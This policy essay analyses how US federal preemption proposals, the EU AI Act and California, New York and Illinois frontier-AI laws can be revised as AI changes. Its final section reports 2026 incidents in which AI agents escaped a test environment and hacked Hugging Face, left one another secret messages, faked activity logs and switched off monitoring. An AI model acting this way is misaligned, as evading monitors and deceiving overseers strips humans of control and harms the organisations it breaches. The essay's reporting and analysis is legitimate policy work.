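On March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a statute. Its framework would let states keep general laws on fraud and consumer protection, laws protecting children, and decisions about where to build data centers. Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026) quotes it as saying that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development." David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said a patchwork of 50 state regimes threatened America's lead. The exceptions answered many of the objections that had defeated the moratorium. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, told AP the list read like an attempt "to build a larger tent." Blackburn, who had brought down the moratorium, called the framework a roadmap.

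The June 2026 draft bill that used California's definitions came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would have stopped states from legislating on how developers build AI, while leaving them free to regulate how people use it. In return, it would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and undergo outside audits. Both the limit on states and the requirements for developers would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

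This answered the opponents of 2025 much better than Cruz had, because Congress would have put federal rules in place when it suspended the states' rules. The shared expiry date also gave both sides a reason to negotiate again, since industry would have lost its protection from state rules and safety advocates would have lost the federal duties.

Still, 203 state legislators from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter against the freeze. They feared that companies would use it in court against many kinds of state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said in December. The internet tax moratorium was also supposed to last three years.

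Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It covered only developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP, and would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on them in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. SB 53 and the RAISE Act deal with those areas, which are also the core of Fiefia's bill.

| Proposal | What states would lose | What happened to it |
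|---|---|---|
| House budget bill, May 2025 | Enforcement of nearly all AI laws for ten years | The House passed it and the Senate rewrote it |
| Senate text, June 2025 | The same, as a condition of federal money | The Senate struck it, 99–1 |
| Blackburn–Cruz compromise, June 2025 | The same for five years, with more exceptions | Blackburn withdrew within days |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Laws on how developers build AI, for three years | The sponsors introduced a narrower bill |
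| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on frontier developers in three areas | Trahan is rewriting it |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Only laws weaker than the federal one | She has published an outline without the full text |

The November 2026 elections changed the bargaining. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, and will take control in January. On November 19 Trahan published an outline that changed the FRONTIER Act's clause to "floor preemption," under which a federal law overrides only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

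A federal floor would let states tighten their rules as AI changes, a freedom that opponents of the 2025 ban wanted to keep. States could not loosen a rule below the federal level, even if it proved pointless, and only Congress could correct a mistake in the floor itself. Someone would also have to decide whether a state law that requires different paperwork counts as "more protective."

Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, says his industry wants "a harmonized national approach," and a federal floor would not provide one. The Democrats are four votes short of the 60 they need to pass an ordinary bill in the Senate, and Trump, who would have to sign it, has asked for a "minimally burdensome" standard. Jung's warning that preemption gets harder with time has held up so far, since the most favorable proposal for the industry in Congress has shrunk from a ten-year ban on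 nearly all state AI laws to a bill that may leave the strictest of them in force.

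## Can the EU's rules be changed as AI changes?

The EU's first formal amendments to the AI Act took effect on July 27, 2026, five days short of two years after the Act entered into force (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). That is quick for a law that took more than three years to make. But speed is only one part of legal flexibility, because legislators can amend a law quickly without correcting its mistakes.

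### A yardstick for legal flexibility

Collingridge judged a decision by how quickly and cheaply people could discover a mistake and undo it. For a statute, his test comes down to five questions:

1. Who can change the rule? A regulator can usually act sooner than a legislature, though companies may also find it easier to lobby.
2. How long does a change take?
3. Can lawmakers or officials tighten the rule as well as loosen it?
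4. Does the law produce the information that people would need to correct it?
5. Does the law expire, or must someone review it by a set date?

Section 230 does badly on all of them, partly because it doesn't require platforms to report to anyone or Congress to review it by a set date. COPPA does better because the FTC can revise its details, though not its age threshold. The AI Act is similar in that officials can adjust its details but only legislators can change its core.

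### What the Commission can change

The Commission can amend some provisions of the Act by delegated act. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that amended the Act, restates the procedure in Article 97. Parliament and the Council have three months to object after the Commission notifies them of a change, and either can extend that period by three months. If neither objects, the change takes effect. The Commission holds most of these powers for five years from August 1, 2024. They renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects, and either can revoke them at any time.

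Because silence counts as consent, a delegated act can get through when legislators are too busy or divided to pass a bill.

| Part of the Act | Who can change it | In which direction |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses within eight set areas (Article 7) | The Commission, by delegated act | Both, but a removal must not lower protection |
| Compute threshold for models (Article 51) | The Commission, by delegated act | Both |
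| Status of a single model (Article 52) | The Commission, by decision | Both |
| Duties for AI in products such as toys (Article 2, since 2026) | The Commission, by delegated act | Looser only, where product law protects people equally well |
| Code of Practice for models (Article 56) | Experts and companies, with the Commission's AI Office | Both, but companies can refuse to sign |
| Banned practices, the eight areas, definitions, duties for the most powerful models | Parliament and the Council, by a new law | Both |

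The European Commission's first review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (May 2026), explains how the Commission interprets its power to change the high-risk list. It can add a use only if the use belongs to one of the eight areas that legislators named, such as employment or law enforcement, and carries at least as much risk as the uses already listed. To remove a use, it must show that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removing it would not lower the overall level of protection. The review proposed no additions or removals.

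A significant number of the incidents that the Commission studied in its review involved political disinformation. The Commission could add this subject to the high-risk list by delegated act if it judged the risk great enough, because one of the existing areas includes democratic processes. One national government and several outside respondents also raised chatbots that offer emotional support. The Commission concluded that most such chatbots that aren't medical devices fit none of the listed uses. None of the eight areas plainly covers them either, so treating them as high-risk would probably take a new law.

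Articles 51 and 52 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) let the Commission move the 10^25 FLOP threshold for general-purpose models and designate a model below it as posing a systemic risk. Legislators did not change either article when they amended the Act in 2026. The Commission may eventually want to lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient, or raise it as cheaper computation brings more ordinary models above it.

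In October 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, defended the Act's ability to keep up with AI. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), she pointed to the recommendations of a scientific panel of 60 experts. Such a panel can help the Commission decide which models pose a systemic risk. But the Commission can't add to the duties of those models' developers, because Article 55 sets those duties and legislators left it off the list of provisions open to delegated acts. If the experts concluded that every such developer should hire an outside auditor, Parliament and the Council would have to pass a law requiring it, or the companies would have to agree to it.

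The Code of Practice is the most flexible part of the EU's rules on AI models, because officials can have it rewritten without a vote in Parliament. It is also the weakest part, because companies can decline to sign it. Independent experts drafted the code, and the EU published it on July 10, 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. In 2026 legislators removed the Commission's power to approve codes through a formal legal act, reasoning that codes have limited legal effect anyway. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate.

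Even a voluntary text can become hard to change. In October 2026 the EU published a legal study of Commitment 8 of the code, which covers who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. The study, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), interprets the commitment by its wording, context and purpose, much as a court reads a statute, and turns part of it into a detailed checklist. If developers organize their risk departments around that checklist, revising the commitment will disrupt them more than it would have in 2025.

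### What only legislators can change

The Commission cannot add to the list of banned practices in Article 5. Its review found that the bans on manipulating people or exploiting their vulnerabilities did not cover AI systems that generate sexual images of children, or of real people without their consent, because the victims are not the people being manipulated. Legislators added two bans in the Omnibus to close this gap, and the bans apply from December 2, 2026.

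The EU therefore tightened the Act within two years, in one of the parts that are hardest to change. The review probably confirmed that decision more than it prompted it, since negotiators had hoped to settle the Omnibus in late April and the Commission sent its report to the Council on May 20.

Legislators did not fix the definition of "serious incident", which still may not cover a model breaking into a company's computers. The Commission cannot amend the definition, which is in Article 3, so it could broaden the duty to report serious incidents only through its guidelines. It can easily revise the guidelines, but a court can ignore them.

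In 2026 legislators did amend Article 3. They narrowed the term "safety component" and added definitions of small and mid-sized firms, but left the definition of "serious incident" unchanged. They also decided that a company building a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model will usually report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office instead of a national authority.

They may have thought that the guidelines were enough, and a court may agree. But if a developer successfully challenged the guidelines, fully fixing the problem would take another amending law. The Omnibus took a little over eight months from proposal to entry into force, under a pressing deadline. A delegated act needs three to six months after the Commission adopts it, plus time to prepare. It may therefore not save much time when legislators are in a hurry, and is more useful when they have more time.

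### Reviews with little to review

The Act has no expiry date, but the European Commission's *Article 112* sets out a schedule of reviews. The Commission must assess the banned practices and the high-risk list every year while it holds its delegated powers. By August 2, 2028, it must report on whether the eight areas need extending and whether the AI Office has enough power. A year later it must review the whole Act, proposing amendments where appropriate, and in 2031 it must assess enforcement.

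The Commission's first annual review was thorough about method but had little experience to draw on. It sorted 3,791 incidents from an OECD monitor that collects mostly media reports. Almost half fell outside the Act or under other EU laws. About 30% deserved closer study, and two-thirds of those related to the banned practices. The sample ended on May 31, 2025, so the newest incidents were almost a year old when the report came out.

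Most national governments that took part told the Commission it was too early to amend either list, because the high-risk rules had not started and nobody was yet enforcing the bans. Of the 547 responses to the Commission's public consultation, slightly more than 10% proposed new bans and around 20% wanted additions to the high-risk list. The Commission reports that most respondents did not ask it to remove anything, even though companies were the largest group. But if respondents skipped the question about whether the lists were sufficient, the Commission counted them as satisfied, so the figures probably overstate satisfaction.

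The Omnibus has made this shortage of evidence worse. The high-risk rules for the listed uses will now start in December 2027, but legislators did not move the review dates. When the Commission reports on the eight areas in August 2028, it will have at most eight months of experience with those rules, and the rules for AI in products will start that same day. Legislators also won't have the full review in time to decide whether the Commission should keep its delegated powers. To block a renewal, Parliament or the Council must object by about May 2029, but the full review isn't due until August, though the Commission must report on the powers themselves some months earlier.

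Other sources of evidence will come later or provide less. The Commission expects to learn from the Act's regulatory sandboxes, but countries have until August 2027 to open them. Legislators shortened the public registration form for developers who claim that their system is not high-risk even though it belongs to a listed use. The form will be easier to fill in, but outsiders will learn less from it about the cases in which a developer has exempted itself.

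### The 2026 postponement

The high-risk rules were supposed to apply from August 2, 2026. Companies were waiting for harmonised standards, technical documents that explain how to meet the Act's requirements. A developer that follows the standards is presumed to comply.

The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for these documents in May 2023, a month before Parliament adopted its position on the Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated since publication, records that the bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and an extended deadline that August. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, after the rules were originally due to start, and the rest were still in development. Many countries had also been slow to set up the authorities that would supervise the rules.

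The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), proposed on November 19, would have tied the start of the rules to the standards. The rules for the listed uses would have applied six months after the Commission confirmed that enough standards and other support were available, and by December 2, 2027 at the latest. Skladany recommends this kind of trigger. Legislators dropped it and kept the December 2027 date. The rules for AI in products moved by a year, to August 2, 2028.

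Fixed dates tell companies when to be ready, and they stop the standards bodies from deciding in practice when the law begins. But the rules then can't start sooner if the standards arrive early. If the standards are late again, legislators will face the same choice as in 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension. Some probably will anyway, since the EU postponed the rules six days before they were due to apply.

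### Did the EU correct itself or give in?

On a favorable reading, legislators found a practical problem and fixed it in time. Enforcing the rules without standards or supervisors would have burdened careful companies and left careless ones with little risk of being caught. Legislators kept most of the high-risk requirements, added two bans, and gave the AI Office detailed powers to inspect companies and fine them over the AI systems it supervises.

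On an unfavorable reading, the EU legislated before anyone knew how to comply, then yielded to pressure from industry. In the Omnibus's recitals, legislators admit that standards and national authorities were late and that this made the burden heavier than they had expected. The evidence that they yielded to industry is weaker. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reports that banks welcomed the delay, but companies would welcome a delay whatever its cause.

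Missing standards don't explain some of the other changes, which look more like concessions. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff have a sufficient level of AI literacy, only to take measures that support it. Legislators also moved machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime and into separate product law, which they say will offer equivalent protection. Disagreement over the list of regulated products delayed the deal beyond April, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Legislators said these changes would avoid overlap and needless cost. They may be right, but these are old arguments about the burden of regulation and owe little to anything the EU had learned about AI.

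The postponement will also have effects after it ends, because a high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin is exempt until its developer significantly changes its design. By moving the date for listed uses back 16 months, legislators exempted the systems that developers will release in those months. An employer could buy a hiring tool in November 2027 and use it for years without the developer having to meet the requirements. Only systems meant for public authorities have a final deadline, in August 2030. A later legislature could end the exemption, but it couldn't undo the hiring decisions made in the meantime.

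On balance, the delay was a reasonable correction of a mistake legislators had made by setting a start date that depended on documents nobody had written. It is weaker evidence that the EU can correct the Act in general, because companies and governments both needed the Omnibus before August 2. That gave legislators a strong reason to agree, and those who wanted the new bans could add them to a bill that had to pass. There is no such deadline for changing the definition of "serious incident", and developers have little reason to ask for a wider one.

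### The rules on models kept their dates

None of this postponed the duties on general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2, 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, six days after the Omnibus entered into force. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It sent its first formal requests for information before the end of August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Developers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

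Models have no harmonised standards either. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. It was referring developers to the Code of Practice instead, although signing the code doesn't give a company a legal presumption that it complies. So rules can take effect without standards, at least where one regulator supervises a fairly small number of developers and has a detailed code to point to. But the high-risk rules cover employers, banks, schools and police forces, and authorities in 27 countries will enforce most of them. Without common standards, those authorities could easily have required different things from the same product, which the EU had passed a single law to prevent.

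## Can the state laws be changed as AI changes?

Only the legislatures of California, New York and Illinois can change the thresholds in their states' laws, although officials in each state must advise them every year on what to update. All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The heaviest duties apply only to "large frontier developers," companies that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. In the EU, by contrast, the European Commission can change the compute threshold without a new law.

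### How California's regulator became an adviser

An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust which developers the bill covered. Legislators removed that power in September 2025, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the change among those made to address opponents' concerns. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have given its Board a similar power, so SB 53, which he signed, is harder to adapt on this point.

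SB 53 requires a yearly report in place of the attorney general's power. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer." The department usually approves and oversees the state's own IT projects. The enacted text, reproduced in the AGORA archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), gives the department no power to make the changes it recommends.

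If the department finds that a threshold is wrong, changing it requires a bill that both houses pass and the governor signs. SB 53 went from introduction to signature in under nine months. But California bills normally take effect the following January, so a threshold that the department criticizes in its first report would probably stay in force throughout 2027.

The law also directs the department's advice toward keeping the definition aimed at models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development," which may not be the most dangerous ones. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. The committee expected the department to look at definitions based on what models can do, and the law allows that. But nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so considering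 whether developers can tell in advance favors a definition based on compute.

Nobody in California is required to advise legislators on whether the rest of the law is working. Developers report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which must send the legislature anonymized yearly summaries. The office may also share the reports with other agencies, but it doesn't have to send them to the Department of Technology.

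### Rules that companies rewrite themselves

The most adaptable part of SB 53 is the framework that each large frontier developer must write and publish. The framework must cover ten subjects, including which capabilities the developer would treat as dangerous, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages risks from using its models internally. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer that breaks its own framework can owe up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois copied this system, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

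A developer can therefore replace an outdated test for dangerous abilities without asking anyone. It can also replace a demanding test with an easy one, because the law doesn't define what counts as a good reason for a change. Legislators have left much of the updating to the companies that know the technology best and have the most to gain from weaker rules. Publication offers some protection, since rivals, journalists and officials can compare the old version with the new one.

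Officials can make one kind of change themselves. If federal incident-reporting rules are at least roughly as strict as California's, the state's Office of Emergency Services may let developers follow the federal rules instead. It must withdraw the option if the federal rules no longer qualify. New York has the same arrangement but requires copies of the federal reports. In Illinois, a federal law could substitute for the whole state act, but only if it also requires comparable independent audits, which no act of Congress yet does.

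### New York's replacement law

New York has already replaced its law once. When Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she wrote that it "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" and that legislators had agreed to change it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York governors often sign bills after reaching such agreements. Hochul signed the follow-up law, called a chapter amendment, on March 27, 2026.

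The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeals the 2025 text and replaces it with one that takes effect on January 1, 2027. Much of the new text matches California's statute word for word. It drops the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, but it lowers the threshold for a catastrophe from at least 100 people killed or seriously injured to more than 50.

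Three months is fast, but it is little evidence of whether New York can correct the law from experience, because nobody had any experience with it yet. Hochul could demand changes because she could have vetoed the bill, and no governor will have that leverage over a law already in force.

The rewrite also seems to contain a small mistake. It exempts companies' risk assessments of their internal use of models from public records requests, but it cites section 1421, and companies submit those assessments under section 1422. California's law puts the duty to submit them in its section on frameworks, so the New York drafters probably moved the duty and forgot to update the reference. A court would probably read the clause as legislators meant it, but only the legislature can correct the wording.

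The amendment moves oversight of New York's law from the attorney general to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The office can write rules to implement the law and may "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency, such as requiring developers to send it their frameworks.

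The office can use this authority, which Davis Wright Tremaine calls broad, to ask for more information, but not to drop a statutory duty that turns out to be pointless or to change the compute or revenue thresholds. A developer might even argue that the power to "consider" new requirements doesn't include the power to impose them.

Still, the office should be better placed to advise than California's Department of Technology. It will receive the incident reports itself, and the large developers must pay its costs, which should help it hire experts. From January 2028 it must report every year on any part of the law that it thinks needs updating.

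### Audits in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026, making Illinois the first state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). California's legislators had dropped an audit requirement from SB 53. The Illinois audits begin in January 2028.

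Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the audit's result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's framework and transparency rules. The auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls and recommends improvements. The developer then publishes the auditor's report, with redactions to protect trade secrets, security and public safety.

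These audits are more likely to show that a company is ignoring its own framework than that the framework is too weak, because auditors mainly check whether the company has complied.

The state's emergency management agency must recommend updates to the law by January 1, 2029, when it should have a first round of audits to consult. But the act gives the agency no general power to write rules. Other Illinois bills had broader provisions for updates. *HB4705* provided for rulemaking by the attorney general, and a separate bill with the same title as the final act would have had a state department review its definitions and standards.

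The table sets out how the three laws answer the questions about flexibility that the EU's rules faced.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change the thresholds | Legislature | Legislature | Legislature |
| What officials can change | Which federal incident rules developers may follow instead | The same, and they can probably add reporting duties | Which federal laws can replace the state act |
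| First advice on updates | By January 2027, on three definitions | From January 2028, on the whole law | By January 2029, on the whole law |
| Does the adviser receive the incident reports? | Not automatically | Yes | Yes |
| Independent audits | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Expiry date | None | None | None |

Because none of the laws expires, a duty that proves useless will last until some legislator takes the trouble to remove it.

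### How the threshold ages

The 10^26 figure comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023, according to MultiState's *California's Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* (2025). In September 2025, very few models had reached it.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computation behind AI models, has put the largest known training run of 2025 at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and growth at about five times a year. If that pace continues, fixed thresholds age quickly:

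| Year | Largest training run (FLOP) | The states' 10^26 threshold, as a share of it | The EU's 10^25 threshold, as a share of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 1/5 | 1/50 |
| 2026 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 1/25 | 1/250 |
| 2027 | 1.25 × 10^28 | 1/125 | 1/1,250 |

At the same growth rate, the largest training run of 2023 would have used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Biden's threshold was about five times larger than any known training run that year, but in 2027 it could be less than a hundredth of the largest.

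Growth may slow. The California committee cited a projection that some models would use about 100 times as much computation in 2026 as in 2023, and 10,000 times as much by 2030. The first figure also implies nearly fivefold growth a year, but the second implies only about threefold growth a year after 2026. At that rate, the states' threshold would still be about 1/80 of the computation used at the frontier in 2027.

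The number of models above the compute threshold would also grow. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in 2025 that 45 to 148 models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 103 to 306 would exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25. Many of them would be far behind the frontier models the definition is meant to cover.

Legislators could tie the threshold to the frontier instead, for example by covering every model trained with at least a tenth as much computation as the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning estimated that a rule like this would cover roughly 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. But companies rarely publish how much computation they use, so a developer might not know whether its next model would be covered. California's department has to consider this problem because, under the law, it is supposed to prefer definitions that developers can apply early.

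### When less compute buys more ability

Legislators could raise the threshold if the laws covered too many models. Cheaper training causes the opposite problem, because it can let a capable model fall below the threshold.

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of language model performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match the largest model of 2025 with 10^26 FLOP about 19 months later, and an equally capable model could then escape the state laws entirely. The estimate comes from general performance tests, so it may not hold for dangerous skills, and the trend may not last. But it shows why raising the threshold is risky. If legislators raised it to 10^27 to spare developers behind the frontier, they would immediately exempt any new model the size of 2025's largest.

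Inference scaling, or spending more computation on a finished model's answers, also makes training compute a poorer guide to ability. If a model can break into a certain computer system on one attempt in ten, and the attempts are independent, someone who runs it 20 times has about an 88% chance of getting in at least once. An attacker doesn't need to know in advance which attempt will work, because a successful break-in is obvious.

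None of the state laws counts that extra computation. They do count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that developers use to teach models to reason, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by moving work to a later stage of training. But two models trained with the same amount of computation could pose very different risks, depending on how much computation their users can pay for.

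The California committee acknowledged that more efficient training might reduce the compute needed for a model capable of catastrophic harm, but legislators left models behind the frontier to a future law. Until they pass one, a small developer with a dangerous model below 10^26 FLOP has no duties under SB 53. According to MultiState, Wiener had the law cover every frontier developer partly to answer Newsom's worry about small companies. It still doesn't cover the small, specialized models that Newsom mentioned in his veto.

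### What the revenue test changes

The $500 million test greatly reduces the burden if the laws cover too many models. A smaller company that crosses the compute line must report serious incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and publish some basic facts about each model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. It doesn't need a safety framework, and in Illinois it doesn't need an auditor. Even if a hundred models cross the line by 2028, the heavy duties will apply only to companies that can afford them.

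The revenue test also leaves gaps. A startup could raise billions of dollars from investors and train one of the world's largest models before it has sold anything, and it would still count as small. Because the laws use the previous year's revenue, a fast-growing company gets an extra year before it counts as large. The laws do include affiliates' revenue, so a rich company can't make itself count as small by moving its AI work into a subsidiary with no income.

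Enforcement is also weaker for small companies. In all three states, the main penalty clause applies only to large developers. A smaller developer that conceals an incident breaks the law, but the attorney general can't fine it under that clause.

A revenue threshold will probably stay useful longer than a compute threshold, because $500 million will still be a lot of money in 2030. But revenue measures whether a company can bear the cost of regulation, not whether its models are dangerous. California's department could recommend changing the threshold, but under the law the definition should pick out "well-resourced" developers, so the department would have trouble justifying a test based on risk alone.

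### Should officials be able to move the thresholds?

There are serious arguments for leaving these numbers to legislators. Deciding whom to regulate is a political choice, and voters can remove legislators. If the attorney general could redefine "frontier developer", a later officeholder might extend the law to companies that legislators had deliberately left out. In California, the attorney general is also the only official who can sue for penalties under the law, so one person would decide both who must obey it and whom to sue. An agency may also be easier to lobby, because few voters follow its rulemakings.

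But the law's reach can change even if legislators leave the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. As companies spend more on larger training runs, the threshold covers more of them every year. As engineers find ways to train models with less compute, dangerous models may fall below it. Neither change requires a vote, and both can happen whether or not officials have the power to respond.

Legislators can also delegate narrowly. For example, they could let an agency move the threshold within a range of 10^25 to 10^28 FLOP and give themselves 90 days to cancel any change. The EU's delegated acts already work in a similar way. California's SB 53 lists factors to consider when choosing a definition. That list could provide much of what is needed to control a regulator, but legislators used it only to guide an adviser.

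New York's approach would address the worry about the attorney general, because the attorney general sues for the main penalties but a separate office writes the rules. Letting the rule-writing office adjust the compute threshold would expand its powers only modestly, and a mistake would be easy to reverse.

Replacing compute with another measure is a bigger decision. A test based on what a model can do, or on how much computation its users can buy, would cover different companies and impose different costs, so legislators have good reason to keep that choice for themselves. But they will have to make it quickly if a model trained with little compute turns out to be dangerous before the yearly advice has persuaded them to act.

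## What did the incidents of 2026 show about the laws and the argument?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, programs that pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision, could hack computers. Hundreds of them escaped a test environment that was supposed to be isolated, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened a lawsuit against OpenAI in November. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face. OpenAI told the public on July 21.

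Similar disclosures followed. Anthropic checked more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had entered other organizations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. Models from Google and Meta also entered other companies' systems during tests, according to cash.ch's *Kalifornien verklagt OpenAI wegen Hacking-Attacken*. In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau.

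Nobody is known to have died or been injured in any of these incidents, and this mattered a great deal under California's law.

### Did SB 53 require a report?

SB 53 gives a frontier developer 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident." The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed four kinds of incident. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The report must state whether the incident involved internal use of a model, so legislators expected to hear about some models the public had never used.

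| What counts as a critical safety incident | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|
| Someone gets at a model's weights without permission, and a person dies or is hurt | No known death or injury |
| A catastrophic risk materializes and does harm | Far below the law's scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is hurt | OpenAI lost control, but with no known death or injury |
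| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe | Arguable |

On August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Snow was clearly right about the provisions that require a death, an injury or a catastrophe.

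Snow's argument was weaker on deception. METR, a research group that OpenAI allowed to investigate, found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The law excuses deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior," but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. The breach could qualify under the law if the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. METR published its findings about two weeks after Snow spoke, so he may not have known about the logs.

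OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This disclosure fits the law's wording better, but the developer is still the first to judge whether the risk of catastrophe has risen enough to require a report, and it can honestly decide that it hasn't.

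Legislators had foreseen this kind of event. Their definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. But they required harm on a scale that almost no first incident would reach. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators had weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

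No report to the state about these incidents is publicly known. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." The public can't easily find out, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The office's anonymized yearly summaries, which begin on January 1, 2027, cover only critical safety incidents it has reviewed. If the office keeps to Snow's reading, its first summary may leave out the best-known AI incident of 2026.

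Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs." That overstates how updatable this part of the law is, because the yearly advice on updates does not have to cover what counts as an incident.

On August 22, OpenAI itself called on California to strengthen the law (Chen 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It wanted developers to be required to monitor models during training and evaluation for behavior that could defeat other organizations' security, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*. A year earlier, it had warned Newsom against fragmented state rules in a letter that did not mention SB 53. The new proposal would make another escape less likely, but Diario TI's account includes no change to the definition of an incident.

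By early October Newsom had signed two bills meant to strengthen safeguards on AI systems and an executive order calling for research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

### Where the evidence came from

SB 53's supporters had promised that it would produce evidence. In November, Ziosi (2026), writing with Scott Singer, a lead writer of the 2025 California report, and others, still described the law in *Trust but Verify* as a way to ease the evidence dilemma by generating information for future policy. They also wrote that once-hypothetical risks had become "serious, documented concerns," but SB 53's reporting duty played no visible part in documenting them.

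| What the public learned in 2026 | How it came out |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face noticed the attack, and OpenAI announced it |
| About 1,200 agents found a shared message board, and 700 joined the attack | Outside researchers investigated with OpenAI's permission |
| Claude models entered three organizations' systems | Anthropic reviewed its own tests |
| Agents took over a German website in May | Reuters connected the episode to OpenAI in September |
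| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing | OpenAI told California's attorney general, who put it in a lawsuit |

A stricter reporting duty might have done little to speed up disclosure of the Hugging Face breach, since OpenAI announced it within 15 days of finding out. The case for such a duty rests on earlier events. OpenAI has acknowledged that it noticed irregular activity in May, and the German episode stayed out of the news until September. If the state had received a report that spring, officials could have asked about the test environment before the agents reached Hugging Face.

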